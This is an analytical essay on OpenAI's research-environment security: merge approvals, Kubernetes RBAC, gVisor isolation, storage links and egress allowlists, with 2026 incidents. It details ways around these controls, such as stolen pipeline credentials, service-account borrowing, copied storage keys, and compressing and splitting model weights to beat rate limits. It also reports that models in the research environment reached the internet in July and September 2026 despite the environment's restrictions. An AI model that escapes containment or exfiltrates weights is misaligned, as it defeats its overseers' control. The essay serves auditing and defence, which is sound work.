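OpenAI configures its research infrastructure through infrastructure as code. Engineers describe the systems they want in text files instead of clicking through the cloud provider's settings, and software adjusts the cloud to match. The files can specify which storage accounts exist, which roles can read them and which outside addresses programs can contact. This makes it practical to set up thousands of machines in the same way, and it leaves a history of every change. But one added line could let a new role read a storage account, and the software would apply that line like any other.

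NIST lists the ability to change "the rules governing access control" as a separate privilege. It also singles out access lists, firewall rules, security settings and key-management information, because a change to any of them could make a system stop enforcing its security policy. Such a change can do more damage than an improper grant of access. A grant through AccessManager covers one employee and, for sensitive resources, expires, whereas a bad line of infrastructure code could open the storage to hundreds of people until somebody noticed.

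OpenAI's infrastructure changes pass through a CI/CD pipeline. Continuous integration (CI) builds and tests each change automatically, and continuous delivery (CD) rolls out the changes that engineers have accepted. Engineers accept a change by merging it into the deployment branch, so it makes sense for OpenAI to require multi-party approval there. Code-hosting systems normally record who wrote and approved each change, so an auditor could check OpenAI's claim by searching a year of merges for any without the required approvals.

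The auditor would first need to know whether the person who writes a change counts as one of the parties approving it. If so, OpenAI's rule may amount to ordinary code review, since at many software companies one person writes a change and one other person reviews it. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply-chain risk, gives the relevant safeguard for outside staff in *G.3.2 Separation of duties*. A company can deny contracted developers permission to move their own code into production.

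NIST's entry on changes, CM-5(4), is more demanding than its entry on access. According to the text reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, two qualified people must approve and implement a change. They must be skilled enough to judge whether the change correctly carries out what the organization agreed to, and they are accountable for the change. OpenAI doesn't mention the reviewers' qualifications or accountability.

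The reviewers' skill matters a lot here because a dangerous code change is harder to recognize than a dangerous access request, and a second reviewer doesn't help if both miss the problem. An access request names a person and a resource, while a code change might run to hundreds of lines and never mention weights because the harmful part is in a template that many storage accounts share.

OpenAI mentions "humans in the loop" for role requests but not for merges, so its wording would allow an AI reviewer to be one of the parties approving a merge.

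### Ways around the merge rule

A pipeline that changes the cloud's settings needs credentials that allow those changes, and someone who steals the credentials could change the settings without merging any code. OpenAI says it restricts who can create, access and trigger infrastructure pipelines to protect the secrets available to the CI/CD service. It similarly restricts access to the workers, the machines that carry out the pipeline's steps.

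Each restriction blocks a plausible attack. Someone who can create a pipeline could write one that only prints the credentials. Someone who can trigger an existing pipeline might be able to make it run their own unreviewed copy of the code with the pipeline's permissions. Someone who can log in to a worker could wait for a legitimate job to start and read the credentials from the machine's memory.

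OpenAI has picked the right things to restrict, but it doesn't say how many people still have access, or whether creating a pipeline or logging in to a worker takes more than one person. If one engineer can do either alone, that engineer may be able to bypass the two-person rule for merges.

Another gap is that administrators of the code-hosting system can often switch off the approval requirement, merge a change alone and switch the requirement back on. AccessManager has the same weakness, since somebody must be able to edit the policies that set how many approvers a resource needs. The merge rule protects those policies if OpenAI keeps them in its infrastructure code, but it might not if an administrator can edit them through a settings page.

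No organization can remove such powers completely, but it can make sure that their use is recorded. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* includes NIST's separation-of-duties advice that the security staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. Tenable's *AU 9(5)* gives an older wording of another NIST entry, which requires two people to approve moving or deleting chosen audit records. OpenAI doesn't mention either safeguard. The second would be particularly useful because the log of approvals is the main evidence that the other two-person rules worked. An administrator who can delete entries alone can bypass those rules and then delete the evidence of having done so.

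### What "enforced on every change" could mean

OpenAI also writes that CI enforces the expected configuration on every change to its infrastructure, "usually multiple times per day". This sentence has two plausible meanings, and only one supports the conclusion that unauthorized settings can't last long.

On one reading, the pipeline compares the live systems with the code and corrects any differences, which engineers call drift. If an administrator opens up access to a storage account by hand, the next run closes it again. On the other reading, continuous integration (CI) tests each proposed change against a set of rules and rejects, say, a change that would expose storage to the public internet. This check examines only the code, so a setting that someone changed by hand on a live system could survive indefinitely. CI usually means testing code, which favors the second reading, but "Expected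 configuration is enforced" sounds more like the first.

Even on the stronger reading, the timing depends on how often engineers make changes. Suppose the pipeline runs on weekdays at 9:00, 12:00, 15:00 and 18:00. If someone alters a setting just after the 12:00 run, the change lasts about three hours. If they alter it just after the last run on Friday, it lasts until Monday morning, 63 hours later. Copying a terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so either window would be long enough to take a large set of weights if nothing else prevented it.

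Regular correction therefore works best when it also alerts someone. If the pipeline detects that someone has manually opened access to the weights storage, it should alert a security engineer to find out who did it and what they read. Silently repairing the setting would remove the easiest clue.

If the software checks only the resources in the code, the comparison also won't detect a storage account that someone created outside it. Temporary access grants start and end throughout the day, so the code probably can't list them all, and the pipeline has to leave some permissions alone. An improper grant among those could go undetected.

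An auditor could safely answer most of these questions by manually changing a setting on an empty test account. The auditor would then check whether the pipeline restores the setting, how long that takes, and whether anyone asks about the change.

### Exceptions and emergency access

OpenAI writes that it is sometimes "vital" to allow exceptions with "appropriate compensating controls", which are substitutes for the safeguards an organization has waived. For example, a researcher who needs data from a website that is not on the approved list might get access for two days, using a single machine that can't read any weights, with a log of everything the machine sends.

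There is a good case for allowing exceptions. Researchers often need things that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. If exceptions are never granted, some researchers will work around the rules without the security team knowing, for example by moving data to a system with looser controls. With a formal exception, the team at least knows where the weak spot is. Exceptions can also improve security. If an attacker is exploiting a flaw overnight, merging the fix with one approval and getting the second in the morning may be much safer than waiting.

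OpenAI doesn't say which rules people can waive, who decides, or how long an exception lasts. This omission weakens its other claims, including those about multi-party approval. If a single manager can waive the requirement for two approvers, a thief needs to fool only that manager.

Exceptions also accumulate unless someone closes them. If OpenAI granted five a month and never closed any, 60 would be open after a year, many of them for projects that had already ended. If it closed each one after a month, about five would be open at any time.

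A useful record of exceptions would show, for each one:

- the rule that OpenAI waived, and the person or workload and the resource involved
- why the normal route wouldn't work
- the compensating control, with evidence that it was actually running
- who approved the exception, and whether they were independent of the requester
- when it was due to end, and when it did end

With this record, an auditor could test the post's claims despite the exceptions. A merge with too few approvals would count against OpenAI's account only if the record had no matching entry from before the merge. OpenAI could also publish a few totals without helping attackers, such as how many exceptions are open, how many affect weights storage and how many are past their end date.

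OpenAI had to do a similar review in a hurry in the summer of 2026. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed changes. In mid-August, a significant number of the workloads using its upcoming Astra model had still not resumed. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the affected workloads had been running under exceptions. An up-to-date record of exceptions would have listed any that were.

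The 2024 post doesn't discuss emergency access. Under the older wording of NIST's two-person rule, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* preserves, organizations do not require a second person when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. NIST no longer makes that exception and only tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring a second person in such cases. Both versions concern public or environmental safety, so neither would cover a stalled training run.

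The catalog also has an entry for overriding access controls in general. NIST requires an audit trail and allows an override only by roles and under conditions that the organization has defined. Its examples of such conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical missions or business functions. An AI company could easily argue that a failed training run costing millions of dollars threatens a business function, so it needs to define the conditions narrowly before an emergency occurs.

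Most emergencies at an AI lab probably require someone to stop a job, cut a connection or suspend an account, not to open the weights. The commentary on LessWrong suggests that each of its four groups should have a "big red button" to halt things until everyone has had time to think. A mistaken halt can be very expensive, but it doesn't expose the weights, so OpenAI could let one person stop a workload while requiring two people to open the weight storage.

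## Isolating research workloads with Kubernetes and gVisor

Researchers who have permission to use a model's weights usually write a program to load them, then submit it to the research clusters, where it may run for weeks. OpenAI then has to control what the program can do as well as what the researchers can do.

Kubernetes, the open-source software that runs these programs, treats a large cluster of servers as one pool. The researcher specifies which program to run, how many processors it needs and which storage it will use. Kubernetes finds machines with room, starts the program and restarts it if a machine breaks. Each program runs in a container, a package that holds the program and its supporting files and restricts its view of the machine. Containers that have to run together form a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes can start. Administrators can divide a cluster into namespaces,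 which separate one team's pods from another's.

According to a customer profile from the Kubernetes project, OpenAI started running Kubernetes on Amazon's cloud in 2016 and moved to Azure in early 2017. Christopher Berner, then head of infrastructure, said OpenAI used it mainly for batch scheduling, which means queueing jobs and running them as machines become free. The profile is about speed, cost and portability. It is decent evidence that OpenAI's research runs on Kubernetes and Azure, but it doesn't show how securely OpenAI set up either.

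### From a request to a running job

Suppose a researcher wants to test a half-trained model on a set of programming problems. They connect to the research environment through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link, and send the job description to the cluster's API server, which handles requests to inspect or change the cluster. In its guide to API access, the Kubernetes project describes what happens next:

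1. The API server authenticates the sender.
2. It checks whether the sender is authorized to create the job.
3. Admission control examines the job's settings and can change or reject them.
4. The API server records the job, and Kubernetes can then start it.

Kubernetes keeps no list of users. It accepts a username from whatever sign-in system the administrators have connected, which at OpenAI is presumably Entra ID. Leftover permissions are therefore risky. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, an attacker who can create an account with the same name as a deleted user inherits any permissions still assigned to that name.

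Role-based access control (RBAC) handles the second step. An administrator writes a role, which lists permissions such as creating and deleting jobs, and a binding, which gives the role to a person, a group or a service account (an identity for programs). According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a binding can apply to one namespace or to the whole cluster. The researcher in the example might be allowed to create jobs only in the model-testing namespace. OpenAI says its RBAC policies follow the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs.

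RBAC rules can only grant permissions, not deny them. To keep contractors from reading passwords, an administrator has to make sure that no binding for any group a contractor belongs to allows it. A researcher who has changed teams twice and never left the old groups has the permissions of all three teams. A role can also contain a wildcard, which stands for every kind of resource, including kinds that don't exist yet. Members of one built-in group skip the RBAC check.

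A cluster could therefore use RBAC everywhere and still give most people far too much access. To test OpenAI's claim, an auditor would have to compare the access each person gets from all their bindings with what their work requires. OpenAI also doesn't explain how RBAC works with AccessManager, whose grants for sensitive resources expire. Kubernetes bindings don't expire, so any that administrators write directly will stay in force until someone deletes them.

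In the third step, pieces of code called admission controllers check the job's settings. A single rejection stops the job, whereas in RBAC a single permission is enough to allow it. Admission controllers typically check for "privileged" containers, which have nearly complete control over the machine they run on and could use it to read other jobs' data. They can reject a job with such a container even if the researcher has permission to create jobs.

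OpenAI writes that its admission policies set "a security baseline" for container privileges and network access. Kubernetes publishes a standard called Baseline and a stricter one called Restricted, but OpenAI may not mean either. OpenAI could name the standard it uses without helping attackers much, and outsiders could then look up what it forbids.

Admission controllers have limits too. According to the Kubernetes reference page on them, they cannot block read requests, so RBAC alone has to stop people from reading stored passwords. They check a job when someone submits or changes it, so a stricter rule added later may not affect a job that is already running. A permission meant for relaying requests to individual machines also lets its holder run commands in any pod on those machines, bypassing both admission control and the audit log. Even the seemingly read-only form of the permission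 allows this.

### Borrowing a program's credentials

Research jobs need passwords and keys, for example to open storage. OpenAI says it keeps these in key management services, which are dedicated systems for storing secrets, and uses role-based access control so that "only authorized workloads and users can retrieve or modify them". This should be safer than relying on Kubernetes' built-in storage, which by default keeps secrets unencrypted, in a format (base64) that anyone can decode with a standard tool.

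However, a program has to be able to read any password it uses. A researcher whose role doesn't let them read a secret may still be able to submit a job that uses it and add a line of code that prints it. According to the Kubernetes project's advice on secrets, anyone who can create a pod that uses a secret can also see its value.

Permission to create jobs in a namespace implicitly gives a person access to the secrets and storage volumes that pods there can use. It also lets them run a job as any service account in the namespace, with all that account's permissions within Kubernetes. The Kubernetes project advises using separate namespaces for different levels of trust, because boundaries within a namespace "should be considered weak".

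Kubernetes service accounts could undermine the approval process for model weights. Training jobs have to read and write weights, so OpenAI probably gives some service accounts permission to do so. If one of those accounts is in the model-testing namespace, any researcher who can create jobs there might be able to run a job under it and read the weights without being approved for access.

OpenAI requires multi-party approval for "access grants" to the storage, but it is unclear whether permission to create jobs counts as such a grant. If it doesn't, OpenAI could close the gap by requiring the same approval for that permission, or by using an admission controller to limit which service accounts each person can use.

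Separate namespaces reduce the number of people who can read each model's weights. Suppose 60 researchers work in six teams of ten, and each team has a service account that can read its own model's weights. If everyone shares one namespace, each researcher can use all six accounts, so all 60 can read every model's weights. Giving each team its own namespace cuts that to the ten people on the model's team.

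To find out who can read the weights, an auditor therefore needs a list of the people with direct access and a list of everyone who can create jobs in a namespace that contains a service account with access to weights. The auditor also needs to look for an approval for each person on the second list. OpenAI doesn't say how it divides its clusters into namespaces.

### Limiting what a running job can reach

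Once the job is running, network policies determine which other machines it can contact. An administrator writes a policy that selects pods, usually by label, and lists the connections they may make. OpenAI helps protect stored weights by listing the outside destinations its jobs may contact, and Kubernetes determines which jobs such a list applies to.

According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod can send traffic anywhere until a policy that covers outgoing traffic selects it. After that, it can make only the connections that some policy allows. Like RBAC roles, the policies add up, so one that allows all destinations cancels the effect of any stricter ones on the same pod. Each standard policy also applies to only one namespace, so to deny outgoing traffic by default across a cluster, administrators have to put a policy in every namespace, including each new one, or use a third-party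 product that can apply a default everywhere.

A policy also does nothing unless the cluster has a network plugin that enforces it. Kubernetes accepts and stores the policy either way, so an administrator could have a complete set of sensible rules and no protection. Cisco (2026) wrote in a June blog post that OpenAI had chosen Isovalent, a product Cisco acquired in 2024 whose open-source core, Cilium, can enforce such policies. The post advertises Cisco's own product and appeared two years after OpenAI's account, but it does suggest that OpenAI takes this layer seriously.

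Some pods use the network connection of the machine they run on instead of getting their own. The most common network plugins can't distinguish these pods' traffic from the machine's, so they ignore the pods when applying network policies. Admission control can close this gap by refusing any pod that asks to use the machine's connection. OpenAI says its admission policies control network access, and this may be what it means. If so, an exception to the admission policies could also exempt a pod from the network policies, even if nobody edited them.

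OpenAI says its policies define how workloads communicate with external services. It doesn't mention traffic between research jobs, which network policies can also restrict. Without such limits, someone who took over a minor experiment might be able to connect to a more sensitive job on the same cluster.

### What the default settings leave open

Kubernetes is fairly permissive until administrators tighten it:

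| Feature | Default | What administrators need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic from pods | Unrestricted | Write policies and install a plugin that enforces them |
| Built-in storage for secrets | Unencrypted | Turn on encryption or use an outside service |
| Service account credentials | Kubernetes places them in pods automatically | Turn this off for jobs that don't need them |
| Checks on container images by an outside service | Off | Turn them on and supply the service |
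| Checks on privileged containers | On, but the namespace's labels affect how strict they are | Choose strict labels and limit who can change them |

If its account is accurate, OpenAI changed the first of these defaults and added an outside service for secrets. Its admission policies probably cover privileged containers as well, though it doesn't say how strictly. OpenAI doesn't discuss the other two rows. Readers can tell from the tools it names which protections were available, but how well they protected OpenAI depended on thousands of settings that it has understandably kept private.

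### gVisor's second kernel

The controls described so far rely on a program staying inside its container. Ordinary containers can fail to ensure this because they all share the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and devices. A program uses system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file. The kernel also keeps containers apart, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to take over the machine and everything running on it.

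gVisor, which Google developed and later released as open source, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. In an introduction for security researchers, the gVisor project explains that this second kernel runs as an ordinary application, in what engineers call user space, and has few privileges of its own. When a program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and handles it in its own code.

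For example, when a program requests its process number from the kernel, gVisor supplies it from its own table of the processes in the sandbox, without involving the host. For other requests it has to call the host, but it makes only a limited set of calls, and strict filters block the rest. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code. gVisor's developers also wrote it in Go, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

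gVisor does not protect anything that the sandbox has permission to use. If a job needs model weights and OpenAI gives it access to them, a malicious program inside gVisor can read them as easily as one outside it. It therefore protects the weights mostly in an indirect way, by keeping a risky job that has no access to them from taking over a machine that does.

The protection is also weaker for jobs that use graphics processors, as much AI research does. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, the software passes operations for these processors to the drivers in the host's kernel. A program in the sandbox might therefore still be able to exploit a flaw in a driver.

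### The cost of the extra layer

In the measurements in gVisor's *Performance Guide*, pure computation slows down very little, because the program's instructions still run directly on the processor. In one test, training a small image-recognition network took about as long under gVisor as in an ordinary container. Programs that constantly make system calls slow down much more, and gVisor's networking is less efficient than the host's.

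gVisor slows a program more when the program spends a larger share of its running time on system calls. If gVisor made each call take five times as long (an invented figure), a program that normally spends 2% of its time on them would take 0.98 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08 times as long to run, and one that spends 40% would take 0.6 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 times as long.

Most of the guide's tests used gVisor's slowest method of intercepting system calls. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) announced a much faster one in April 2023, more than a year before OpenAI published its account, so speed alone would have been a poor reason to keep jobs that mostly do computation out of gVisor. OpenAI had a better reason to exclude its largest training runs, because they involve many machines continually exchanging data over the network and mostly run code that its own staff wrote.

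The other drawback is limited compatibility. gVisor's developers had to rewrite the Linux kernel's functions from scratch, and a program can't use any function they haven't rewritten. Researchers often depend on new or unusual software, so some of their jobs might fail. gVisor's *Production guide* advises against using gVisor for everything.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to use gVisor only for tasks it considered higher-risk, though OpenAI doesn't specify those tasks or say what isolation the others had. In 2024, the obvious candidates for gVisor were jobs that ran software from outside the company and jobs that ran code written by a model, since nobody could review all of that code beforehand.

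Outsiders have found gVisor in at least one OpenAI product. In 2026 the blogger pncnmnp had ChatGPT run a command in its code-execution container that prints the kernel's start-up messages. The output began with "Starting gVisor..." and continued with one of several jokes that gVisor's developers included in place of real messages. ChatGPT is a customer product, so this doesn't show what the research clusters use. But an auditor with access to those clusters could run the same command in a sample of jobs and find out within minutes which ones were using gVisor.

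### The isolation requirement of August 2026

In August 2026, after the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it now requires stronger isolation for research workloads that execute "model-generated or otherwise untrusted code". The rule also covers software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, such as a program that grades a model's answers. OpenAI has added network controls designed so that taking over one workload is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

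Before the summer of 2026, some research jobs were probably running model-written code with weaker isolation than OpenAI now considers acceptable, since OpenAI would hardly need to introduce this requirement if all such workloads already met it. Those jobs may have run in ordinary containers, or they may have already run in gVisor and OpenAI no longer thought it was enough. OpenAI doesn't name the old method or the new one, but its wording, which puts "sandboxes" in parentheses after "stronger isolation", slightly favors the idea that some jobs had no sandbox at all.

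A talk that July by Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, makes the other explanation plausible too. As The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* reports, he argued that sandboxes for AI agents should use microVMs rather than containers or gVisor. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps separate it from the host. Bhardwaj pointed out that an attacker might break gVisor first and then the host's kernel, and said OpenAI had chosen microVMs for its agent sandboxes. Google Cloud, by contrast, introduced gVisor as offering isolation similar to a virtual machine's. Bhardwaj's view matters more here because it indicates what OpenAI's engineers thought of gVisor by 2026, although the talk doesn't establish how many research jobs had moved to microVMs.

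None of this contradicts the 2024 account, in which OpenAI promised gVisor only for some tasks. But it does mean that readers should not have inferred from that sentence that OpenAI isolated every job that ran untrusted code. The risk had also grown since 2024. At that time, a model's code was more likely to damage a machine by accident than to escape a container, so leaving some jobs in ordinary containers was easier to defend than it would be now.

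The new requirement is easier to check than the old sentence because it defines the jobs it covers by what they run. An auditor could pick jobs that execute model-written code and check how each one is isolated. But OpenAI wrote only that it had "defined and started implementing" the requirements, so in mid-August an ordinary workload without the new isolation might have shown only that the work was unfinished. Running a workload that used the Astra model without that isolation would have been a violation, because OpenAI said those workloads would stay paused until they met the new standard.

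The requirement also depends on which code OpenAI trusts. A job that runs only a researcher's own program might not need the stronger sandbox, even if it can access a complete set of weights.

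## Storing model weights and limiting traffic out of the research environment

A research job that uses a model's weights has to read them from storage over a network. To steal the weights, a thief would also have to send them out of the research environment. OpenAI protects the storage with private links and Azure's permission checks, and limits outgoing traffic with an allowlist.

### What a private link protects

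OpenAI keeps its research weights in Azure storage accounts. A storage account holds files and has its own address on the internet, like a website. By default, anyone can send a request to that address, and only permission checks block unauthorized access.

A private link adds a second address that works only inside the customer's own private network. A training job sends its request to that address and receives the weights over Microsoft's network instead of the public internet. Adding the link doesn't close the public address, which the customer has to do separately. OpenAI says the purpose is to "reduce exposure to the Internet", which could mean that an account has no public address or that it still accepts requests at one. An auditor therefore has to check both that each account has a private link and that its public address is closed.

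A private link works well against outsiders once the customer has closed the public address. If an engineer accidentally pastes a storage password into a public code repository, a stranger who finds it would still have to get into OpenAI's private network before downloading the files. The link also limits the harm if an administrator mistakenly makes a folder readable by anyone, because only people and programs on the private network can reach it.

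A private link doesn't stop a dishonest researcher, an attacker using a researcher's account through the VPN, or a malicious program in a job that can load the weights, because each is already inside the environment with valid permission to read them. The link also doesn't restrict the cloud provider's own engineers, whom OpenAI's May 2024 post included among the people who must not be able to reach the weights.

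### Keys and copies

OpenAI writes that access to the storage also requires "authentication and authorization through Azure". Azure accepts several kinds of credentials, and some fit with OpenAI's other controls much better than others.

Access tied to an individual researcher fits best. The researcher signs in through Entra ID, and Azure checks whether they have a role that can read the files. AccessManager's expiring grants presumably work this way. But each storage account also has account keys, which are long passwords that belong to the account rather than a person. Anyone who has a key can read everything in the account until an administrator replaces that key. Someone with the right permissions can also create a signed link, a web address that works for anyone who has it until it expires.

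An account key or signed link could keep working after a person's approved access expires. If an engineer's role let them view an account key during an approved 8-hour grant, they could copy it and still use it weeks later from inside the network. Azure's list of people who can read the weights wouldn't include the engineer, because the key isn't tied to a name. A company can turn off account keys with one setting per storage account, which also disables any links signed with them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it has done this, but an auditor could check in minutes.

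It is also unclear which files each rule covers. OpenAI applies private links to storage for "research model weights", but multi-party approval to storage with "sensitive model weights", so some weights may need less approval. That would be sensible for small test models, which would be of little use to a thief. Unfinished versions of important models are harder to classify. A training run that saves a version every six hours for 90 days produces 360 of them, and one from the last week might be nearly as useful as the finished model.

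These protections apply to the storage account rather than to the file, so if a researcher copies weights into a general-purpose account to run a quick experiment, the copy gets whatever rules that account has. An auditor who looks only at the accounts OpenAI has labeled as sensitive would miss the copy. Searching all research storage for very large files would be a better test, and a fairly easy one, because few other things in a research environment are as large as a terabyte of model weights.

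### What ordinary encryption would add

OpenAI's 2024 account doesn't say that the weights were encrypted. They almost certainly were encrypted on disk, because Azure automatically encrypts all data in its storage accounts. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk from a data center, but not against a person or program with permission to read them, since Azure decrypts the data for every authorized reader.

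Encryption would protect the weights better if OpenAI held the keys separately and required another approval to use them. A storage administrator who gave themselves access to the weights file would then get only scrambled data. OpenAI uses key management services for passwords and similar secrets, but it doesn't say that it uses them for weights.

### How the allowlist works

OpenAI's allowlist lets computers contact only the addresses someone has added to it. Many networks instead use a blocklist, which allows contact with any address except known threats. A blocklist is nearly useless against a thief, who can rent a new server that isn't on it.

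Research jobs use many cloud services that normally have public addresses, and each would need its own entry on the list. OpenAI says it keeps the list short by reaching these services over private links where it can. A short list is easier to review and contains fewer outside companies whose security OpenAI has to worry about. OpenAI doesn't say how many entries the list has.

The rule on outbound traffic is one of the most checkable claims in the post, because a single unapproved connection would count against it. OpenAI writes that "Network traffic to hosts not on the allowlist is denied" and does not limit the rule to particular tasks or machines.

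An auditor should try the same connection from several places, because different machines may follow different rules. These should include an ordinary research job, a pod that uses its host machine's network connection, a machine that builds the infrastructure, and a computer that researchers log in to. A successful block shows only that the rule worked that day. The auditor could check traffic logs from the previous few months to see whether anything had got through earlier, provided that the logs covered every way out.

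### The rule and the result

It is easy to read the egress claim as a promise that weights can't leave. Three different statements are involved:

1. OpenAI has configured its network to refuse connections to unlisted hosts.
2. No program in the research environment actually reaches an unlisted host.
3. Nobody gets the weights out.

OpenAI's account states the first and implies the second through its unqualified wording. The third is the purpose of the rule, but OpenAI doesn't promise it.

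A network can be configured to block outbound traffic and still let some through. The software that enforces the rules may have flaws, or someone may connect a new machine in a way the rules don't cover. An auditor who only reads the configuration would miss both problems, so it is also important to try real connections.

The second can also be true while the third is false. Suppose the allowlist includes a popular dataset-sharing website where anyone, including a thief, can open an account. A rule that checks only the website's name can't distinguish an upload to OpenAI's account from an upload to the thief's. A private link is safer in this respect because it can lead to a single storage account instead of the whole service. So an auditor learns less from the number of entries on the list than from how many of them accept uploads from the public.

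Weights might also leave through a researcher's laptop. Egress rules typically govern connections started by programs inside the network, but researchers connect from outside, through the VPN, and the data they request comes back over the same connection. A researcher with a valid grant might therefore be able to download a weights file without any program in the cluster contacting an unlisted host. OpenAI could prevent this by blocking large downloads over the VPN or by letting researchers work with the files only on machines inside the environment, but it mentions neither measure.

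These gaps are more serious because the allowlist is the only one of the post's four protections for weights that directly stops someone who can already read them from sending them out. Multi-party approval and private links make it harder to gain access to the weights, and detection may raise an alarm once a theft is under way or finished.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

An allowlist limits where data can go, but not how much of it. OpenAI's 2024 account doesn't mention any limit on the volume or speed of outgoing traffic. Model weights are large files that take time to send, which helps defenders, but a fast connection removes most of that advantage.

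A hypothetical one-terabyte weights file contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send it. The table compares other speeds. Microsoft says some of its login warnings can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, so the table also gives the share of the file that a thief could send in that time.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Share sent in 48 hours |
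|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | All of it |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 17% |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 1.7% |

At the two higher speeds, a thief could finish within a single 8-hour access grant. At 1 megabyte per second, the thief could send only about 29 gigabytes per grant, or 2.9% of the file, and would need 35 grants to send all of it. A low speed limit would therefore make expiring permissions and slow alarms much more useful than they would be alone.

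The limit would have to apply to the environment as a whole. If each job could send 1 megabyte per second, a thief with 100 jobs could split the file among them and finish in 2.8 hours. The limit also has to allow for the thief shrinking the file first. Developers often shrink models by storing each number less precisely, which usually makes them somewhat worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, has 117 billion numbers, which would take up 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but the model fits on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the terabyte file to 250 gigabytes, which would take 2.9 days to send at 1 megabyte per second.

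A tight limit might be less disruptive than it sounds, because many jobs receive much more than they send. A program's request for a web page, for example, is usually far smaller than the page. If 5,000 jobs each sent a 1-kilobyte request every second, together they would send 5 megabytes per second. If OpenAI set the limit at that rate, a thief who used the entire allowance could take the file in 2.3 days, but every other job would lose its connection and people would quickly start asking why. A thief who used only 5% of it to avoid attention would need 46 days.

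Limiting outbound traffic is difficult because OpenAI also has to move weights out of the research environment. When it releases a model, the weights have to reach the systems that serve customers. It may also need to move them between clouds, now that its staff build tools to protect weights on Azure, AWS and GCP. These transfers need fast routes, and any route exempt from the limit would be an obvious target for a thief. OpenAI could require separate approval for each transfer on such a route and check the destination every time. The post doesn't describe how OpenAI makes these transfers, so it is unclear what protections apply to them.

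### Press reports from July 2025

Several outlets reported OpenAI's egress rule as news a year after the company had described it in the present tense. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which credits the Financial Times, lists keeping internal systems offline by default among the main steps in OpenAI's response to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. SiliconANGLE (2025) includes a hardened "deny-by-default" approach to internet connections among OpenAI's "other new measures". An article on Design & Reuse uses OpenAI's own phrase, "deny-by-default egress policy", and says the policy is meant to prevent leaks of the models' key parameters. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the company had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

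The reporters may have mistaken an old rule for a new one, or OpenAI may have extended the rule in 2025 from its research environment to other internal systems, which would fit The Decoder's wording. The rule may also have had gaps in 2024 that OpenAI closed later, in which case the June 2024 account described the rule as in force before it fully was.

SiliconANGLE adds that OpenAI had "air-gapped" portions of its infrastructure, or physically isolated them from outside networks. This is stronger than an allowlist because it leaves no network route to the outside. SiliconANGLE links the isolation to "critical data", which may or may not include model weights. OpenAI had argued in May 2024 that weights have little use unless they are online, so it probably couldn't air-gap most of the weights it was using. Backups and retired models would be easier to isolate.

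OpenAI continued to include egress controls in its public description of its security. *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, names them alongside access controls and infrastructure hardening as the basis of the company's defenses.

### Internet access in July and September 2026

Models in OpenAI's research environment reached the internet in July and September 2026 despite the environment's restrictions, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

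This shows that by 2026 the restrictions were not reliably achieving their purpose, but the egress claim may still have been true in June 2024, when OpenAI made it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got past the intended boundaries "despite existing controls".

A program reaching the internet is also not evidence that anyone stole model weights. To steal them, the program would still need permission to read the weights, or a way around the access controls, and enough time on an outgoing connection to send a very large file. Neither OpenAI's August account nor the articles by Forlini and EconoTimes mention stolen weights.

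The incidents are still relevant to the weights because the same kind of barrier was supposed to contain both the models and the weight files. An egress rule applies to a connection whether a thief, a careless researcher or a model opened it. If a model can find a way through, a skilled person running a job on the same cluster might find one too.

### What OpenAI changed

The network controls OpenAI announced in August 2026 are meant to stop an attacker who takes over a single workload "or supporting service" from reaching the internet. A supporting service is a program that many jobs rely on, for example to fetch data. It can be a more valuable target than any one job because it may have connections the jobs lack. OpenAI also says it removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

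In a hypothetical setup, a research job can contact only one internal service, and that service can contact only three outside websites. A separate firewall, which neither the job nor the service can change, blocks all other outside connections. An attacker who takes over the job can reach only the service. If they then take over the service too, they can reach the three websites but not a server of their own. If the service itself enforced the limit instead, an attacker who took it over could connect to anything.

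OpenAI's August wording suggests that one compromise might previously have been enough, at least for some workloads. Its 2024 account already described the security of the research environment as "defense in depth", which means using several layers of protection so that no single failure defeats them all. There were several layers between an outsider and the weights, but there may have been far fewer between a program inside the environment and the internet. OpenAI didn't specify how many when it described the egress rule.

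OpenAI promises only that the new design will protect against a single compromise, not two in a row. The September incident came about a month after the August announcement, in which OpenAI said it had only "started implementing" its stronger requirements. The incident therefore doesn't prove that the layered design fails when complete, but it is a reason not to treat the announcement as proof that the problem was solved.

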